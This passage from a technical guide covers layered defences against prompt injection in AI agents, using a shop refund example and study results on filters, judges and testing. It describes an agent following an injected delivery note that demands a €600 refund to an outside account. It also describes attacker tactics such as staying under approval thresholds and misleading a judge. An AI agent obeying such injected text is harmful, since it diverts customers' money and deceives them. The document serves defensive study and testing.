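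The false-block rate is even higher per task, because a task can involve several calls. At 5.9% per call, about one in six refunds like Dana's, with three calls each, would have at least one call wrongly blocked. A chain that wrongly blocks 0.5% of calls would interrupt 9.5% of tasks that need twenty calls, though some of those tasks would recover after a retry. Most alarms would also be false if illicit calls are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example.

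Relying on this formula instead of measuring the assembled chain is risky. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards for chat models and estimated from separate measurements that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. A stage that rewrites a prompt or adds instructions changes what the next stage has to judge, which separate tests can't capture.

### One injected request from start to finish

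Dana asks for a refund on order 1042. The agent looks up the order, and the delivery note in the result contains an injected instruction to refund €600 to an outside account and to put a link in the confirmation email. In this example, the shop lets the agent write confirmations in its own words, so the email has to go through a judge.

| Stage | Information available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Dana's login, the query | returns order 1042 and no other |
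| Input screening | text of the delivery note | scores it just below the threshold and lets it through |
| Tool selection | the order is Dana's and not yet refunded | offers `issue_refund`, withholds `send_email` |
| Decoder | the schema and the call so far | excludes the outside account, so the model writes €600 to `card_on_order` |
| Rule check | the whole call, the order record, the log | refuses, because the shop owes €60 |
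| Rule check, second try | €60, and the confirmation button Dana pressed | allows |
| Payment service | the original payment, today's total | pays €60 to the card, once |
| Tool selection | the payment service has confirmed the refund | offers `send_email` |
| Judge | the email, the policy, the order record | refuses, because the link isn't the shop's |
| Judge, second try | a plain confirmation | allows |
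| Mail service | recipient, number of emails sent | holds the email for ten minutes, then sends it |

Dana gets the refund and an ordinary email, even though the screen missed the injection and the agent kept trying to follow it. The later stages stopped the attack without having to recognise it as one, by detecting that €600 wasn't the amount owed and that the link wasn't the shop's.

Suppose the developer forgot to turn on strict mode, and the model writes the outside account as the destination. The rule check rejects the call at its destination test. If a bug had also removed that test, the payment service would be the last check, since its own rule allows refunds only to the original card.

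A more careful attacker would ask for €60 to be sent to the outside account. The amount would be correct, and because it is below the €500 approval threshold, staff would never see the call. The system therefore needs to check the destination even if large refunds require approval.

The judge's refusal is the least certain decision in the table. If the judge had also read the delivery note, it could have been misled by a claim there that the shop had just adopted a new web address. A standard template would have had no place for the link.

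### LivePI's two layers

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a combination of defenses on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running with real email, chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all under the testers' control. The 169 attacks came through channels such as emails, documents, code repositories and group chats, and had goals such as transferring money or turning off the firewall.

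Without the defence, 10.7% of attacks succeeded when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded with every model, partly because OpenClaw's own software labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, a fault that changing the model cannot fix.

The defence's first layer searches incoming text for patterns typical of injections. Its second layer applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. If several rules match, the strictest applies. A suspicious score from the first layer can also cause the second to hold a call. Once the agent has accessed a secret, later calls that could send data out need review.

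The defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero with GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent. On 123 harmless tasks with 899 tool calls, it sent eight calls to review and blocked one. These nine calls were 1% of the total, but if each fell in a different task, the defence interrupted about 7% of tasks.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules specifically for the resources in the test, including wallets, firewalls and email, and they say that the result isn't a general safety claim. A call sent to review also counts as stopped, which assumes that the reviewer would refuse it. The harmless tasks rarely involved the resources that the seven rules protect, so a business whose agent handles payments constantly would probably see more interruptions. The results cover both layers together, so they don't show how much the text patterns contributed.

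### Parallax's two settings

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a chain of four tiers: fixed rules, then pattern matching alongside a trained classifier, then a language model, and finally a person. The language model receives only the proposed action, without the conversation, so that injected text elsewhere can't influence it.

Fokou tested the chain without an agent, feeding 280 harmful tool calls and 50 legitimate ones straight into it. This method assumes that an attacker already controls the model completely. It was also necessary because the three models in a preliminary run refused to propose any of the harmful calls, with or without the filters.

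| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The settings differ only in which actions the classifier checks. By default, it skips seven kinds, such as writing files and sending email, and leaves them to the language model. At maximum security, it checks everything. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks, and the language model caused the other four. The classifier reported a confidence of 1.00 in its false blocks, which occurred because it was trained on injected prompts and harmless text, not tool calls.

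Of the three harmful calls that passed by default, one deleted a temporary file, one sent data to a plausible-looking web address, and one listed the computer's environment variables, which can contain passwords. Each might be fine in some tasks. Withholding the conversation makes the judge hard to manipulate but leaves it without the context needed to identify the task.

Both rows probably overstate the system's performance. Early tests exposed gaps in the rules, which Fokou fixed before the final run by adding 17 patterns and rules for credential files and system paths. Fifty legitimate calls are also too few to establish a low false-block rate. Even if the true rate were nearly 6%, about one such test in twenty would produce no false blocks.

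In the run that blocked all 280 calls, the fixed rules stopped 43, the patterns and classifier 163, the language model 73 and the simulated person 1. Each call is counted under the first tier that stopped it, and later tiers never judged it, so these counts don't show how many calls would get through if one tier were removed.

### Adding checks one at a time in the intent-graph audit

In the audit by Shavit, a model turns the user's request into a plan called an intent graph before the agent reads any tool results. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any argument values the request determines, and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan.

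In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who is invited to an event. The plan contains calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an injected instruction to email an outsider. When the agent tries to follow it, the audit blocks `send_email` because that tool isn't in the plan.

The table covers several versions of the audit on 76 tasks. A flagged task has at least one call that the audit stopped or marked for review.

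| Checks | Attacks that reach a harmful step | Harmless tasks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and argument values | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tools, values and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Tools and values, reading always allowed | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

The list of tools accounts for most of the reduction in attacks. Checking argument values halves the remaining attacks but doubles the number of harmless tasks that are flagged. Checking the order of steps reduces attacks by only another 2.3 percentage points and nearly doubles the number of blocked tasks. The argument check would probably prevent more attacks in a shop, which can get the right values from its records. In the test, it had nothing to enforce in 61% of the plans' steps because the request didn't determine any values.

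Shavit also added a judge, but used it to release flagged calls instead of stopping more. The judge, GPT-5.2, reviewed each flagged call without access to tool results. In the version that checks tools and values and always allows reading, the judge reduced the share of harmless tasks that were flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% in a single set of plans. Across the versions where reading was always allowed, it released none of the flagged harmful calls, which numbered 242 in the larger set.

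A judge in this position can only make the chain less strict. If the rules miss a share $m$ of illicit calls and the judge wrongly releases a share $r$ of the illicit calls the rules catch, then a share $m + (1-m)r$ of all illicit calls gets through. Letting more illicit calls through is reasonable when a rule blocks many legitimate ones, as a guess about which tools a task needs might. The shop shouldn't let a judge overrule the check on who owns an order.

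### Removing one stage at a time

The shop should run the same attacks and the same harmless tasks in each of these set-ups:

| Set-up | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No filters | Do the attacks work at all? |
| One stage alone | What can this stage catch? |
| All stages except one | What would the shop lose without it? |
| All stages | What still gets through, and which honest customers suffer? |

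With five stages, that makes twelve set-ups. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) follows a similar plan, with no defence, two kinds of defence separately, and then both together. Each comparison should change only one thing, but the paper's combined version also adds two further controls, so any extra protection might come from those.

A stage can be useful even if removing it makes no difference. If the decoder already enforces the destination, removing the destination rule from the rule check will change nothing until someone turns strict mode off. The shop should therefore also test the rule check with the decoder unconstrained. In the cumulative test of OBPE, by contrast, each added protection prevented failures that the earlier ones had missed.

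Test results for one model may not hold for another. *AgentShield* (2026) describes traps such as fake tools and fake credentials that no legitimate task needs. With GPT-5 mini, the fake tools raised most of the alarms. With Llama 3.3, only the fake credentials raised any, although that model followed very few attacks. The detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. The traps raised an alarm in 26% to 37% of all attempted attacks, but in 91% to 100% of those that succeeded against commercial models.

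Some limits can be tested exactly. *AgentWall* (2026) set a limit of 30 calls a minute and sent 35. The system allowed the first 30 and refused the last five, and its log matched. The shop can test its own limits the same way by requesting a 51st row, a second refund and a payment one cent above the amount owed.

The harmless tasks should include awkward ones, such as a partial refund or a customer who has closed the card account. Whoever writes the rules should see only half of the test cases, because a filter tuned on its own test set will look better than it is.

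### Live runs, replays and adaptive attacks

Replaying recorded calls through a filter takes few resources and is repeatable, but it can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. A replay may overstate security, because a blocked agent might find another route to the attacker's goal. It may also overstate disruption, because the agent might find another way to help the customer. Shavit's figures have both weaknesses, and the live pilot with GPT-5.2 couldn't correct them because no injection worked even without the audit.

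Feeding calls straight into the filters, as in the Parallax test, allows them to be tested even if the model refuses everything. This shows whether the filters would stop harmful calls if the model failed. The shop also needs live runs to find out how often the model fails and whether customers still get their refunds.

Fixed attack texts are useful for comparing versions of a filter, but they are a poor test of how well it resists a persistent attacker. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, fixed texts breached the undefended agents in a small minority of cases, while an adaptive attacker succeeded far more often. Neither kind of attack succeeded against agents with the hand-revised policies.

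An adaptive test should run on a copy of the shop with fake customers and money, and the tester should know how the defence works. The tester should agree on a budget of attempts beforehand and report how success grows with the number used. The test should include more than one method of attack, because a guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another that had a thirtieth of the search budget. The tester should attack the complete chain, because attacks designed to beat each stage separately may not combine into one that beats them all, and the separate results can't predict how well a combined attack would do.

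### Scoring the runs

Where possible, ordinary code should decide whether an attack succeeded by checking where the money went, which rows reached the model and what the mail service sent. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) does this, and it scores attacks and user tasks separately because an agent can complete both in the same run. It uses a model only to judge free text. Code first extracts the relevant field, such as the body of one email. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about it three times, and the majority answer counts.

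Judging a whole run is harder. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, uses a model to judge runs that a check of the final state can't settle. A human expert agreed with the model on 70 of 76 runs. Millstone and colleagues used two models to judge whether answers disclosed protected facts, and the models agreed 94.5% of the time. That figure mostly reflects the easy cases, since agreement was 96.9% on findings of no disclosure but only 73.3% on findings of disclosure. When a judge contradicted the recorded calls and data, the record took precedence.

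Filters can rank differently depending on whether the test counts a call held for review as caught or missed. One of Yang's judges asked for human review in 47 of the 560 dangerous cases. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those cases count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. For a team with nobody on duty at night, the second figure is the relevant one for that shift.

Finally, a result of zero needs an upper bound. If attacks succeed with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

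$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. The shop would need about 3,000 trials without a success to lower the upper bound to 0.1%. For LivePI's 169 attacks, the bound is 1.8%.

Even that bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the shop will face. Three hundred rewordings of one gift-card request are closer to one trial than to 300. Millstone and colleagues dealt with this by grouping their 71 tasks into 35 scenarios and giving each scenario equal weight.

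The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes a tool, a rule or a model, and record which model answered each call. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the version name recorded with each response.
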